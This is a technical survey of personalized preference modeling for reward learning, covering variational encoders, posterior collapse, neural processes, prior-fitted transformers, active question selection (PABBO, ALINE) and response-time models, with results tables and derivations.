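Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and the decoder's rewards had very different scales for different values of z. This made it hard to train one robot controller for all users. Poddar and colleagues solved the problem by replacing the reward of a state with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other states, which always lies between 0 and 1. They also used the encoder to pick the questions whose answers would provide the most information about z. In the robot simulations, this gave the same performance with about half as many questions.

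Choosing questions this way requires a realistic estimate of the uncertainty about z. The robot experiments varied β between 0 and 1 during training, but the UltraFeedback experiments set it to 0. With β at 0, the objective does not discourage overconfidence about z, as the last row of the ELBO table illustrates. The UltraFeedback accuracy figures are still valid, but the spread of z in those experiments does not measure how uncertain one should be about a user.

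### When the decoder ignores z

Training can also end in posterior collapse, where the decoder predicts the same choices for every z and the encoder outputs the prior for every person, which reduces the penalty to zero. The model then acts as a shared reward model.

The three-type example shows why collapse can easily happen when each person makes few choices. If every user chooses between A and B twice, a model that predicts 0.5 for every choice has an average log probability of −1.386 per user. A perfect model of the three types reaches −1.310. Personalization improves the objective by less than 0.08 per user, so a small amount of noise in z during early training can cancel the benefit.

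Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found this failure in Variational Preference Learning. They suggest that noisy, complicated text comparisons make z unreliable at first, and that the decoder learns not to use it because the prompt and answer are already enough to predict many choices.

To detect collapse, they simulate a user with opposite preferences by taking a real set of comparisons and swapping the chosen and rejected answer in every pair. They then run both sets through the encoder. If the two outputs are the same, the encoder has ignored which answers the user chose. On Pets, the encoder collapsed with an 8-billion-parameter language model but not with a 3-billion-parameter one. With the smaller model, swapping the choices reversed the sign of z's mean and left its variance almost unchanged. The exact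 posterior in the spice example behaves the same way. Its mean is 1.46 for a user who chose A twice and −1.46 for one who chose B twice, with equal variances.

Swap-guided Preference Learning builds this mirror pattern into training. With μ for the encoder's mean and ℓ for the logarithm of its variance, it adds the following penalty:

½ (1 + cos(μ, μ_swap)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ_swap))

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, so the penalty is zero when the two means point in opposite directions and the two log variances point the same way. The coefficient η sets how much the variances count relative to the means.

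The method also replaces the Gaussian distribution over z with a normalizing flow. The encoder produces an additional vector c for the user and another, c_swap, for the invented opposite. Half their difference, (c − c_swap)/2, changes sign when the choices are swapped, and the flow uses it to shift z. Half their sum, (c + c_swap)/2, stays the same, and the flow uses it to stretch or shrink z. The decoder is also less able to ignore z, because it uses z to rescale and shift each answer's vector instead of receiving z as an extra input.

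Kim and Kim compared the methods on Pets and on their own versions of the UltraFeedback data, again with simulated users:

| Data and language model | Shared reward model | Variational Preference Learning | Swap-guided Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, 3B | 57.5% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Pets, 8B | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| Two types, 3B | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% |
| Two types, 8B | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
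| Four types, 3B | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% |
| Four types, 8B | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

The shared model reaches 62% with two types here but 50% in Poddar and colleagues' test, so this version apparently includes many pairs on which the types agree. On such data, the older method gains almost nothing from z. The newer method gains one percentage point with two types and about five points with four types.

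Kim and Kim also counted active units, the dimensions of z whose mean varies noticeably from user to user. With four types, the older method had none at any of the three values of β they tried, while the newer method had between 77% and 96%. The KL penalty is unlikely to be the only cause of collapse, because with two types and the 3B model, 88% of the older method's units were active at β = 3 × 10⁻⁶, but none were when β was a tenth of that. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.4% and 62.0%. An encoder can give different people different values of z without improving its predictions, so a high count of active units does not prove that personalization works.

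The mirror penalty does little by itself. In the 8B model with four types, the penalty alone gave 57.2% accuracy and no active units, the flow alone gave 59.1%, and the two together gave 62.1%. The flow combined with the new decoder also reached 62.1% without the penalty, although that flow already depends on the swapped choices. The new decoder helped most when a quarter of the preference labels were flipped. In that case, the full method reached 61.4% with the 3B model, compared with 58.1% without the new decoder.

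### Training directly on held-out choices

Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, drop both the distribution over z and the KL penalty. Their reward model is a neural process, a network that learns from many small data sets how to predict new observations from a few earlier ones. It computes a single z for each person:

z = h₂( average of h₁(chosen option, rejected option) )

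Each training step picks a user, computes z from up to 10 of that user's comparisons, and adjusts the networks to make 20 other choices by the same user more probable. Although z is a single point, the model's predictions need not be overconfident. In the spice example, 77.9% of users who chose A twice will choose A next, so predicting 0.779 gives the lowest loss. The network can learn to approximate the posterior predictive without representing the posterior.

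One of Kobalczyk and colleagues' tests is simple enough to compare with exact inference. The options are numbers between 0 and 1. One type of user always prefers the larger number, and the other prefers the number closer to 0.5. If the numbers are spread evenly, the two types disagree on half of all pairs, and a user's choice on any one of those pairs reveals their type. After N comparisons, exact inference would therefore predict new choices with accuracy 1 − 0.25 × 0.5ᴺ.

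| Comparisons from the user | Neural process | Exact inference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 99.98% |

The network needs ten comparisons to do what exact inference could do with about three. The figures for exact inference assume that the two reward functions are known, whereas the network has to learn them, but its result with no comparisons suggests that it had learned what the two types have in common. Averaging may be part of the problem, because one disputed pair should settle the user's type however many undisputed pairs accompany it, but its contribution to an average shrinks as the others accumulate. The formula also has no input for the number of comparisons, so it gives the same z to someone who made a choice once and someone who made it twenty times.

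The network did better in a test where it had to identify a user's type from one comparison. Each option had two scores with correlation ρ, and each type cared about only one of them. The lowest possible error rate is

1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

The minimum error is 0% when the scores are perfectly opposed, 25% when they are unrelated, and 50% when they are identical. Kobalczyk and colleagues report errors close to this minimum, although networks trained on more strongly correlated scores had higher errors.

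The same problem appeared with text. On UltraFeedback pairs where helpfulness and honesty favored different answers, ten comparisons brought the neural process close to reward models trained separately for each type. A network trained on data with only half the pairs disputed did significantly worse than networks trained with 75% or 100% disputed. Real comparisons are likely to include many pairs on which most people agree, since helpful answers are often honest too. These pairs make both the person's own comparisons and the training data less informative about individual tastes.

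### A test with real users

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, tested Variational Preference Learning on comparisons by 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of people's preferences about chatbots. Each person had at least five comparisons, with a median of 7 in Chatbot Arena and 22 in PRISM. They selected questions that seemed likely to reveal personal taste and pairs of answers on which several language models disagreed.

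The table shows accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals, on test users' comparisons that were held out of training. The first row is for a language model that judges the answers without any information about the user.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 54.2 ± 4.1% | 53.7 ± 4.1% | 51.7 ± 1.3% | 52.8 ± 1.2% |
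| Variational Preference Learning | 56.7 ± 5.8% | 54.9 ± 5.7% | 58.3 ± 1.8% | 58.2 ± 1.8% |
| Shared reward model | 69.0 ± 5.3% | 68.3 ± 5.5% | 61.7 ± 1.7% | 64.3 ± 1.7% |

The shared reward model did best in every column, but it had much more training data. Ryan and colleagues trained it on the unfiltered data sets, with about 23,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and 43,500 from PRISM. The filtered data had only 23 training users from Chatbot Arena and 280 from PRISM. They held out only the comparisons to be predicted from the shared model's training data, so it could include other comparisons by the test users. For a developer with this much data, learning what people in general prefer helped more than personalizing with the encoder.

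The encoder clearly beat the language-model judge on PRISM, but this does not show that z helped. Training on PRISM also teaches the decoder what its participants have in common, and the judge had no such training. The comparison lacks a shared reward model trained on the same filtered data, which would separate the two effects. In Kim and Kim's experiments, which include such a baseline, the older method's advantage on the UltraFeedback data disappeared.

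### What a posterior over z can tell

In the spice example, θ = 2 means that each additional unit of spiciness adds 2 to the value of a dish, regardless of the inference network. A value of z has meaning only through the decoder, so there is no correct posterior over z independent of the decoder. Reversing the sign of every z in both the encoder and the decoder leaves all predictions unchanged, and it also leaves the evidence lower bound unchanged if the prior is a standard normal. One training run might therefore place people who like long answers at z = 1 and another at z = −1.

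An encoder can still be right or wrong relative to its own decoder. A researcher could freeze the decoder, use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample from one person's posterior over z, and compare the samples with the encoder's output. This would test the inference step, but not whether the model describes people's preferences well. A fully collapsed model would pass perfectly, because when the decoder ignores z, the exact posterior is the prior, which is also what the encoder outputs.

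The training objectives also depart from Bayesian inference in practice. The text experiments use a very small β or none, and they encode one set of comparisons but score the prediction of another. Because of this split, the best output would not be the posterior even with β = 1. For the user who chose A twice, the best output for an encoder scored on one further choice would be 0.148, 0.399 and 0.452, which is much less certain than the exact posterior.

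The claim that these encoders infer preferences therefore depends on how well they predict choices they have not seen. Accuracy measures only part of this, because it counts predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 as equally correct. If a program uses the probabilities to decide whether to ask another question, they also need to be calibrated. People should make about 80% of the choices to which the model gives a probability of 0.8.

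## Transformers trained to predict a person's next choice

Kobalczyk and colleagues' neural process learned to predict held-out choices without receiving anyone's θ. A transformer can learn the same task from records of many people's choices. Given one person's earlier choices and a new pair of options, it outputs the probability that the person will pick each option. It is an in-context learner because it adapts to the person through its input while its weights stay fixed. General-purpose language models are also in-context learners, but they train on all kinds of text.

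### Prior-fitted networks

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-fitted networks, transformers that learn to predict from simulated data sets. Applied to choices, their training loop has four steps:

1. Draw a person's θ from the prior.
2. Simulate that person's choices between many pairs of options.
3. Give the network some of these pairs together with the choices, as the history, and the remaining pairs without the choices.
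4. Compute −log q(choice | options, history) for each hidden choice, and adjust the network's weights to lower the sum.

The number of choices in the history varies at random, so one network can serve both new and long-standing users. Müller and colleagues leave position information out of the input, so the order of the history does not affect the prediction. Each prediction depends only on the history and the pair in question, not on the other hidden pairs.

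Neural posterior estimation uses the same simulated people but scores the network on how well it infers θ. Here θ is used only to help generate the choices, so a real person's purchase record could replace steps 1 and 2.

### From log loss to Bayesian prediction

The argument that such a network becomes an approximate Bayesian predictor rests on four premises:

1. Each training sequence comes from a person drawn from a population, who then makes choices.
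2. The loss is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual choice.
3. The posterior predictive has the lowest possible average log loss.
4. The trained network comes close to this minimum.

In the three-type example, 77.9% of the users who choose A twice choose A again. Predicting the posterior predictive probability of 0.779 for this group gives an average loss of 0.528. Predicting 0.881 gives a loss of 0.569, and predicting 0.5 gives 0.693.

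Müller and colleagues prove the general case. With p for the exact posterior predictive and q for the network's prediction, the average loss splits as it did for neural posterior estimation:

E[ loss ] = E[ H(p) ] + E[ KL(p ‖ q) ]

H(p) is the entropy of p, the average loss from predicting with p itself. Only the KL divergence depends on the network, so the loss is lowest when q equals p.

This makes the third premise a theorem, provided that some setting of the weights reproduces p. When there are two options, the form of the output doesn't prevent this, because a single number describes any distribution over them. The network's internal design could still prevent it, as averaging did in the neural process. The theorem also covers only histories that can occur in training.

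The first premise can fail if a person's choices influence each other. When tastes are stable and the order of choices carries no information, the sequence is exchangeable, meaning that every reordering is equally probable. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from de Finetti's theorem, under which an infinitely exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a θ and then drawn each observation independently given θ. A designer can therefore rely on θ without defining it. But the choices of a diner who tires of curry after eating it twice are not exchangeable, and a network that ignores order will make the same prediction for histories that call for different ones.

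How options reach people also matters. Suppose the training records come from a restaurant where the waiter knows the regulars and recommends spicy dishes only to those who like them. The recommendation then contains information about θ, and the network learns to use it. If a program later picks the dishes at random, the network still infers from a spicy offer that the person likes spicy food. Even without this problem, the network's prior reflects the population in the records, which may differ from the people it later serves.

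The second premise would still hold if the network were trained with squared error, which the true probability also minimizes, but it would fail with absolute error. If 77.9% of a group choose A, predicting A with probability 1 gives the lowest average absolute error, so the network would learn to assign probability 1 to whichever option is more likely.

Müller and colleagues tested the fourth premise experimentally on Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions and have a formula for the exact predictive distribution. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, and the match improved with more training data. They then put a prior on the settings of the Gaussian process, so that the exact predictive distribution no longer had a formula. The network reached a lower loss than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and its inference was 1,000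 to 8,000 times faster. Because the loss differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, the lower loss means that the network's predictions were closer to the exact ones.

A prior-fitted network can also work on real data. On 20 small data sets with 30 labeled examples each, the network's predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by an average of 0.025, compared with 0.066 for the best-calibrated conventional method. None of these tests involved people's choices. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) used a prior made up of several groups, which is closer to a population with distinct tastes. Its 10-layer transformer approximated the Bayes-optimal predictor, but less closely as the number of groups or features grew.

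The average loss can also be low when the network makes large errors on rare histories. If one user in 1,000 has a history for which the right prediction is 0.881 and the network outputs 0.5, this adds only 0.0003 to the average loss. That gives training only a weak signal for correcting the error, however much it matters to that user.

### The same forecast from different beliefs

Even a network that satisfies all four premises outputs only predictions. After two choices of A, the three-type posterior gives 0.779 for the next A. So does complete certainty that θ = 1.26, because σ(1.26) = 0.779. The two beliefs part ways only when more choices come into play:

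| Prediction after two choices of A | Three-type posterior | Certainty that θ = 1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Third choice is A | 0.779 | 0.779 |
| Fourth choice is A, if the third was A | 0.820 | 0.779 |
| Fourth choice is A, if the third was B | 0.632 | 0.779 |
| Third and fourth choices are both A | 0.639 | 0.607 |

Under the three-type posterior, each choice provides information about the user's type and so changes the forecast for the next choice, which doesn't happen when the type is already certain.

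Forecasts for other pairs of dishes can sometimes distinguish uncertainty about a user's preference from certainty. If one dish is two units spicier than the other, the three-type posterior gives a probability of 0.853 that the user will choose it, while certainty that θ = 1.26 gives 0.925. But these forecasts cannot distinguish a new user from one known to be indifferent, since both get 0.5 for every pair.

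Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, make the same point about prior-fitted networks in general, whose output mixes uncertainty that more data would remove with randomness that would remain. The difference doesn't matter if only forecasts are needed, but it matters to a program that decides whether to ask another question, because asking helps with the new user but not with the indifferent one.

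### Simulating future choices

One can still recover a predictor's implied posterior by drawing the next choice at random from its prediction, adding that choice to the history, and repeating. In the three-type example with exact predictions, the share of A in a long simulation that starts from two choices of A approaches 0.119 in 1.4% of runs, 0.5 in 24.0% and 0.881 in 74.6%. The shares are the three types' probabilities of choosing A, and the percentages are the types' posterior probabilities. For a predictor that is certain of θ = 1.26, the share approaches 0.779 in every run.

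Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, show that the loss on whole sequences controls the quality of uncertainty obtained this way. Mittal, Li and colleagues used simulated data to measure the benefit for decisions. One experiment had two options with unknown average rewards and used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible value for each average and picks the option with the higher draw. Regret, the reward lost by not always picking the better option, was up to 60% lower with long simulated sequences than with a single predicted reward drawn per option. In another experiment, a program chose which data points to label. With long simulations, it needed nearly ten times fewer labels to reach the same predictive performance, because it no longer wasted labels on points that were merely noisy.

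These simulations are valid only if the network's predictions fit together over time. Before the next choice is known, the average of the possible updated forecasts must equal the current forecast. The three-type posterior meets this condition:

0.779 × 0.820 + 0.221 × 0.632 = 0.779

Statisticians call it the martingale property. Nagler and Rügamer cite earlier work which found that modern transformers deviate from it substantially.

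Even a network that ignores the order of past choices can make predictions that are inconsistent with stable tastes, as a counterexample by Mittal, Li and colleagues shows. Suppose a network gives option A a probability of 1/3 for each of the first two choices, then gives A a probability for the third choice equal to the share of B so far. Swapping the first two choices doesn't change the third prediction. But after a first choice of B, the network gives A a probability of 1/3 for the second choice and 5/6 for the third, averaged over its predictions for the second. For a person with stable tastes, these two probabilities should be equal.

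In experiments, a standard transformer that processes each example using only earlier ones performed as well as an order-invariant design on sequences as long as those in training, and about 10% better on longer ones. It also needs less computation for long simulations, because it can reuse earlier results instead of reprocessing the whole history at every step.

Nagler and Rügamer keep only the network's first forecast and replace the later ones with a formula that has the martingale property by construction. Their method runs in seconds, but the width of its posterior depends largely on the number of observations and a preset schedule of step sizes, not on what the network has learned about how people differ. Their convergence proof also assumes a continuous outcome, such as a rating or a price, so it does not cover a choice between two dishes.

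### PABBO: comparisons that lead to the best option

The networks described so far work with whatever choices they are given. A program that also chooses the comparisons can learn more from each answer, though a binary answer can reveal only a limited amount. The established method is preferential Bayesian optimization, which aims to find the option a person likes best. It models the person's utility function as a Gaussian process, updates the model after every answer, and picks the next pair using a scoring rule called an acquisition function. The update has no exact formula, so it must be approximated. This approximation and the search for the next pair both take computation, so the person has to wait between questions.

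*PABBO* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces both steps with one transformer. It represents each past comparison as the sum of three vectors, one each for the first option, the second option and the answer. Separate small networks process the two options, because with a shared network, swapping the options but keeping the same answer would give the same sum. The transformer also takes a set of candidate options as input, and processes each one using the history but not the other candidates. A final network, the acquisition head, scores each pair of candidates from their vectors, the number of questions already asked and the total allowed. A softmax, the same formula as the multinomial logit, converts the scores into probabilities of asking about each pair. With 256 candidates there are more than 32,000 possible pairs.

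Nobody knows the ideal next question, so the network learns to choose questions by reinforcement learning on simulated utility functions. After each question, the reward r is the highest true utility among all the options shown so far. Training minimizes

−Σₜ γ^(t−1) × rₜ × log π(pair t | history)

where π is the probability that the network gave to the pair it asked about, and γ = 0.98 gives slightly less weight to later rewards. The simulator has to know the true utilities, but the trained network needs only the answers. Replacing the utilities with rankings during training still gave decent results on a one-dimensional test function.

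This reward gives little guidance early in training, so Zhang and colleagues add an auxiliary task. A second output, the prediction head, predicts a mean and a variance for the utility of each option. During training, they draw a utility for each option in a pair, pass the difference through σ, and apply log loss to the resulting choice probability. The first 3,000 of 8,000 training steps use this task alone. Leaving out this warm-up made the results much worse, but changing the weight of the auxiliary loss after it made little difference.

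The log-loss argument does not apply to either output. The acquisition scores come from a reward, so they are not probabilities of anything about the user. The prediction head uses log loss, but the loss is computed on randomly drawn utilities, which penalizes spread in the draws. If 77.9% of users choose A, a fixed utility difference of 1.26 gives an average loss of 0.528. Drawing the difference as either 0.26 or 2.26, with equal probability, raises the loss to 0.614. Training therefore pushes the variances toward zero even when the person's utilities are uncertain.

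Zhang and colleagues compared PABBO with five Gaussian-process methods by simple regret, the gap between the best possible utility and the best one found:

| Task | Number of features | PABBO's result |
|---|---|---|
| Three standard test functions | 1 or 2 | Lowest regret |
| Tuning machine-learning models, three tasks | 6 or 9 | Lowest regret on average |
| Tuning machine-learning models, harder task | 16 | Second |
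| Candy preferences | 2 | Second |
| Sushi preferences | 4 | Third |
| Hartmann test function | 6 | Worse than most Gaussian-process methods |

For the tuning tasks, PABBO was trained on other data sets from the same collection, while the other tests used networks trained on synthetic functions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PABBO failed on the Hartmann function because that function has many local peaks, unlike the functions used in training. Picking pairs at random often beat some of the Gaussian-process methods on the synthetic functions, so those methods were not always strong baselines.

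On the synthetic problems, PABBO was on average 12 times faster than the fastest Gaussian-process method. The speedup of several orders of magnitude claimed in the paper's abstract can hold only against slower methods. Training took about 10 hours for one feature and 29 hours for four, on up to five graphics processors. A separate network must be trained for each number of features.

The candy and sushi tests do not show how well PABBO works for an individual. The sushi scores are averages over many people, and the candy ranking combines comparisons from an online survey, so PABBO was searching for the group's favorite. A program answered its questions by looking up the scores. The simulated choosers in training also always picked the option with the higher utility, so a real person who prefers A to B one day and B to A the next would produce a history that never occurred in training.

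### ALINE: questions that reveal θ

A program that finds a person's favorite dish may learn little about why they like it. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ALINE*, train a transformer to choose questions that provide information about θ or about future answers, and to output a posterior or a prediction after each one. The inference part learns by neural posterior estimation. The part that chooses questions receives this reward after answer t:

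Rₜ = log q(θ | first t answers) − log q(θ | first t − 1 answers)

Here θ is the simulated person's true value. A question's reward is high if its answer makes the network assign more probability to θ. For a spice-lover in the three-type example, exact inference raises the probability of the true type from 0.333 to 0.587 after one choice of A, and to 0.746 after two. The rewards are 0.57 and 0.24, so a repeated question gets a lower reward than a new one.

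The rewards from all questions add up to the total improvement. Huang and colleagues prove that the average total improvement is at most the expected information gain, which is the average drop in entropy from the prior to the exact posterior. The gap is the average of KL(p ‖ q), the error of the network's posterior. A poor inference network can therefore misdirect the choice of questions, since an informative question may score badly just because the network's posterior is inaccurate after the answer. To avoid this, training uses random questions until the inference network gives reasonable estimates. PABBO needs no such posterior because its reward comes directly from the true utilities.

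One of ALINE's tests concerns preferences. A simulated participant compares two baskets of goods and rates on a scale from 0 to 1 how much better one is than the other. The utility of a basket z is

U(z) = ( Σᵢ αᵢ × zᵢ^ρ )^(1/ρ)

where zᵢ is the amount of good i, αᵢ is its weight, and ρ determines how easily one good can replace another. The network has to infer these parameters and a scale factor.

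| Method | Information gain (lower bound) | Training | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 9.05 | none | – |
| VPCE, which optimizes anew for each participant | 9.40 | none | 789 seconds |
| Deep Adaptive Design | 10.77 | 13.7 hours | 0.0001 seconds |
| ALINE | 14.37 | 13.3 hours | 0.04 seconds |
| RL-BOED | 14.60 | 67.3 hours | 0.0004 seconds |

Deep Adaptive Design and RL-BOED also train networks, but only to choose the questions, so a sampler or another method has to compute the posterior afterwards. ALINE extracts about as much information as RL-BOED with a fifth of the training time. By the 61st participant, ALINE would have taken less total time than VPCE, including training. A slider rating contains more information than a choice between two baskets, so these gains do not directly apply to binary choices.

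ALINE can also concentrate on some parameters and ignore the rest. In a simulated perception experiment, when the target was the observer's detection threshold, it chose stimuli near the limit of what the observer could detect. When the target was how often the observer makes careless mistakes, it chose very easy stimuli, where a wrong answer is unlikely to have another cause. A shop could use the same feature to learn how much a customer cares about price without asking about color.

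Like other posterior networks, ALINE has its prior built in, and Huang and colleagues expect it to be less accurate on data unlike its training data. It also outputs a separate distribution for each parameter, so, like a diagonal Gaussian, it misses correlations between weights.

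## Whether binary choices are enough to adapt to a new person

Most of the networks described so far infer a person's preferences only from which options they picked. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, argue that using such choices alone to adapt to people who were not in the training data is "fundamentally impossible, even with expressive transformer architectures and unlimited data", and recommend also recording how long people take to answer. However, their theorem covers only a network with a single linear attention layer. It does not extend to transformers in general, because many binary choices together do determine θ.

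### One matrix for everyone

Let φ be the difference between the features of the two options, and let y be 1 if the person picks the first option and −1 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, y = 1 has probability σ(φ·θ). Sun and colleagues' network reduces a person's earlier choices to one vector and uses it to predict the next choice:

μ̂ = average of y × φ over the earlier choices

P(y = 1 on the new question) = σ( μ̂ᵀ U φ_new )

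The matrix U contains all the trained weights and is the same for every person. Multiplying μ̂ by Uᵀ gives the network's estimate of θ. With more and more choices, μ̂ approaches

μ(θ) = E[ tanh(φ·θ / 2) φ ]

where E is the average over questions, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. It appears because the average of y for a given question is tanh(φ·θ / 2).

Sun and colleagues first prove that training has a single best U, which converges as the number of examples grows, so a failure cannot be explained by training getting stuck. They then state in Theorem 2 that, for some populations and distributions of questions, the network's probabilities stay wrong for some people even with unlimited choices.

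The proof uses one feature, with φ equal to 1 or −1 equally often. Then μ = tanh(θ/2), and a correct prediction requires U = θ / tanh(θ/2). This is 2.16 for a person with θ = 1 and 4.15 for a person with θ = 4, so no single U suits both. If U is right for θ = 1, the network underestimates everyone with stronger preferences:

| θ | μ | Network's estimate of θ | Predicted probability | True probability |
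|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.462 | 1.00 | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 1.65 | 0.839 | 0.881 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 2.09 | 0.890 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 2.16 | 0.897 | 0.9997 |

The proof uses a population in which σ(θ) is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues show that the best U for this population is below 6. Their derivation contains a stray factor of one half, and the correct value is about 2.60, but the conclusion holds either way. Since tanh never exceeds 1, a network with the correct U can never predict a probability above 0.931, although some people's true probabilities are much closer to 1. The network fails on these people because it fits a straight line to a curved relationship, even though they belong to the training population.

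### What many choices reveal

In the one-feature example, 2 × artanh(μ), where artanh is the inverse of tanh, recovers θ exactly for every row of the table. So μ contains the information about θ, but the linear decoder cannot extract it.

Many binary choices together show how strong a person's preference is, because people pick the worse option less often when their preference is stronger. Someone with φ·θ = 1 picks the better option 73.1% of the time, and someone with φ·θ = 4 picks it 98.2% of the time. Sun and colleagues suggest that μ may be the same for different people, because a binary choice conveys only which option is better and not by how much, but this is true only of a single choice.

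The same holds with many features. For two people with different parameters θ₁ and θ₂, let u₁ = φ·θ₁ and u₂ = φ·θ₂. Then

(θ₁ − θ₂) · (μ(θ₁) − μ(θ₂)) = E[ (u₁ − u₂) × (tanh(u₁/2) − tanh(u₂/2)) ]

Because tanh always increases, the two factors on the right have the same sign, and their product is positive whenever u₁ and u₂ differ. If the features are full rank, meaning that the questions vary in every direction of feature space, u₁ and u₂ must differ on some questions. The right side is then positive, so μ(θ₁) and μ(θ₂) cannot be equal. Equivalently, μ is the gradient of a strictly convex function, E[ 2 log cosh(φ·θ / 2) ], so it never takes the same value at two different θ. Sun and colleagues already assume full-rank features when they prove that training has a single solution.

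Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, cite a standard result that logistic regression on binary choices converges to the person's true parameters, up to a constant factor. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, minimizing its log loss recovers the true choice probabilities for essentially every comparison that occurs in the data. If the model is wrong, the result is the closest Bradley-Terry approximation in KL divergence, and its weights may no longer describe what the person values.

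Recovering θ this way depends on people being somewhat inconsistent. A spice-lover who never made a mistake would choose the spicier dish every time, whether θ was 0.5 or 50. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, study such error-free choices and fix the sum of the weights, so only their relative sizes are unknown. They show that an algorithm can efficiently learn to predict these choices, but that for many distributions of questions it cannot efficiently recover the weights. It can if it selects the questions itself.

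### Taking more than one step

Logistic regression is one decoder that can follow the curve. A simple way to fit it is gradient descent, which starts at θ = 0 and repeats the update

θ ← θ + η × average of ( y − tanh(φ·θ / 2) ) × φ

where η is the step size. At θ = 0 the tanh term is zero, so the first step gives η × μ̂. Sun and colleagues' network computes exactly this, with the matrix U in place of η. It amounts to logistic regression stopped after one step. For the person with θ = 4 in the table, the first step gives 2.09. With the same step size, the estimate reaches 2.49 after two steps and 3.48 after ten, and it continues toward 4.

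*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) constructs transformers in which each layer performs approximately one step of gradient descent, so a transformer with more layers can take more steps. For logistic choices with normally distributed features, the paper proves that a single set of weights works for every θ up to a given length. The mean squared difference between predicted and true probabilities shrinks in proportion to d/N, where d is the number of features and N the number of choices. This result contradicts the claim that expressive architectures cannot adapt from binary choices. However, the required network grows with N, and the proof shows that suitable weights exist without showing that training would find them.

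Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, study training on a related problem. Their transformer uses ordinary softmax attention. In each layer, the attention weights emphasize the examples that the current estimate of θ fits worst, so the layer performs one step of gradient descent with a rescaled gradient. They train one layer to imitate a single gradient step and then apply it repeatedly. They prove that training converges and that the repeated layer's estimate approaches the correct direction of θ as the numbers of layers and examples grow, even for many feature distributions absent from training. However, their simulated choosers make no errors, so the labels provide information only about the direction of θ, not its length. A proof that training produces a good decoder for noisy Bradley-Terry choices would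 have to combine the two results.

### Response time as a measure of strength

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues keep the linear decoder but change its input. They rely on a common finding in psychology that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. The drift-diffusion model describes this by treating a decision as the gradual accumulation of evidence. The evidence starts at zero and drifts at an average rate of φ·θ, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person picks the first option when the evidence reaches a barrier at ½ and the second when it reaches −½.

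This process produces the Bradley-Terry choice probabilities. It also predicts an average decision time t of

E[t] = tanh(φ·θ / 2) / (2 φ·θ)

This is 0.231 for φ·θ = 1 and 0.121 for φ·θ = 4, in the model's units of time. Since the average choice is tanh(φ·θ / 2), dividing one by the other removes the curve:

φ·θ = ½ × E[y] / E[t]

With y/t in place of y, the network's summary therefore averages 2Σθ, where Σ = E[φφᵀ]. This average is linear in θ, so one matrix, U = Σ⁻¹, works for everyone, including people outside the training population. Sun and colleagues prove that the prediction error goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

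The formula divides one average by another, and averaging the ratios of individual answers gives a different result. With one answer per question, the mean of y/(2t) would be 1.79 for φ·θ = 1 and 5.86 for φ·θ = 4, because very fast answers produce very large ratios. Asking more questions does not remove this error. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that K people share the same θ and answer the same questions, and they average the K choices and the K times before dividing.

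Assuming that many people share the same θ undermines the case for needing response times. If they all answer the same question, the share who pick each option is enough to calculate φ·θ, which equals the log-odds. But a new chatbot user does not come with a group of people known to have identical preferences.

Differences in the barrier, a, are another difficulty. A cautious person waits for more evidence, so their barrier is higher and their choices are slower and more consistent. Sun and colleagues set a = ½ for everyone and suggest that any other value can be absorbed into θ. This works for the choices, but the times would also have to be divided by 4a², which differs from person to person. Suppose two people both pick the better option 73.1% of the time, one with a barrier of ½ and the other with a barrier of 1 and half the drift. The formula gives 1 for the first person and 0.25 for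 the second, which corresponds to picking the better option only 56.2% of the time. The second person's options are still ranked correctly, but their preference appears weaker than it is because they are cautious.

### Fewer questions for strong preferences

Response times help when data are limited. Someone with a strong preference picks the same option almost every time, so each additional choice reveals little about whether the preference is strong or very strong. Li and colleagues give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips look alike, but a slow skip suggests that the customer almost bought the product.

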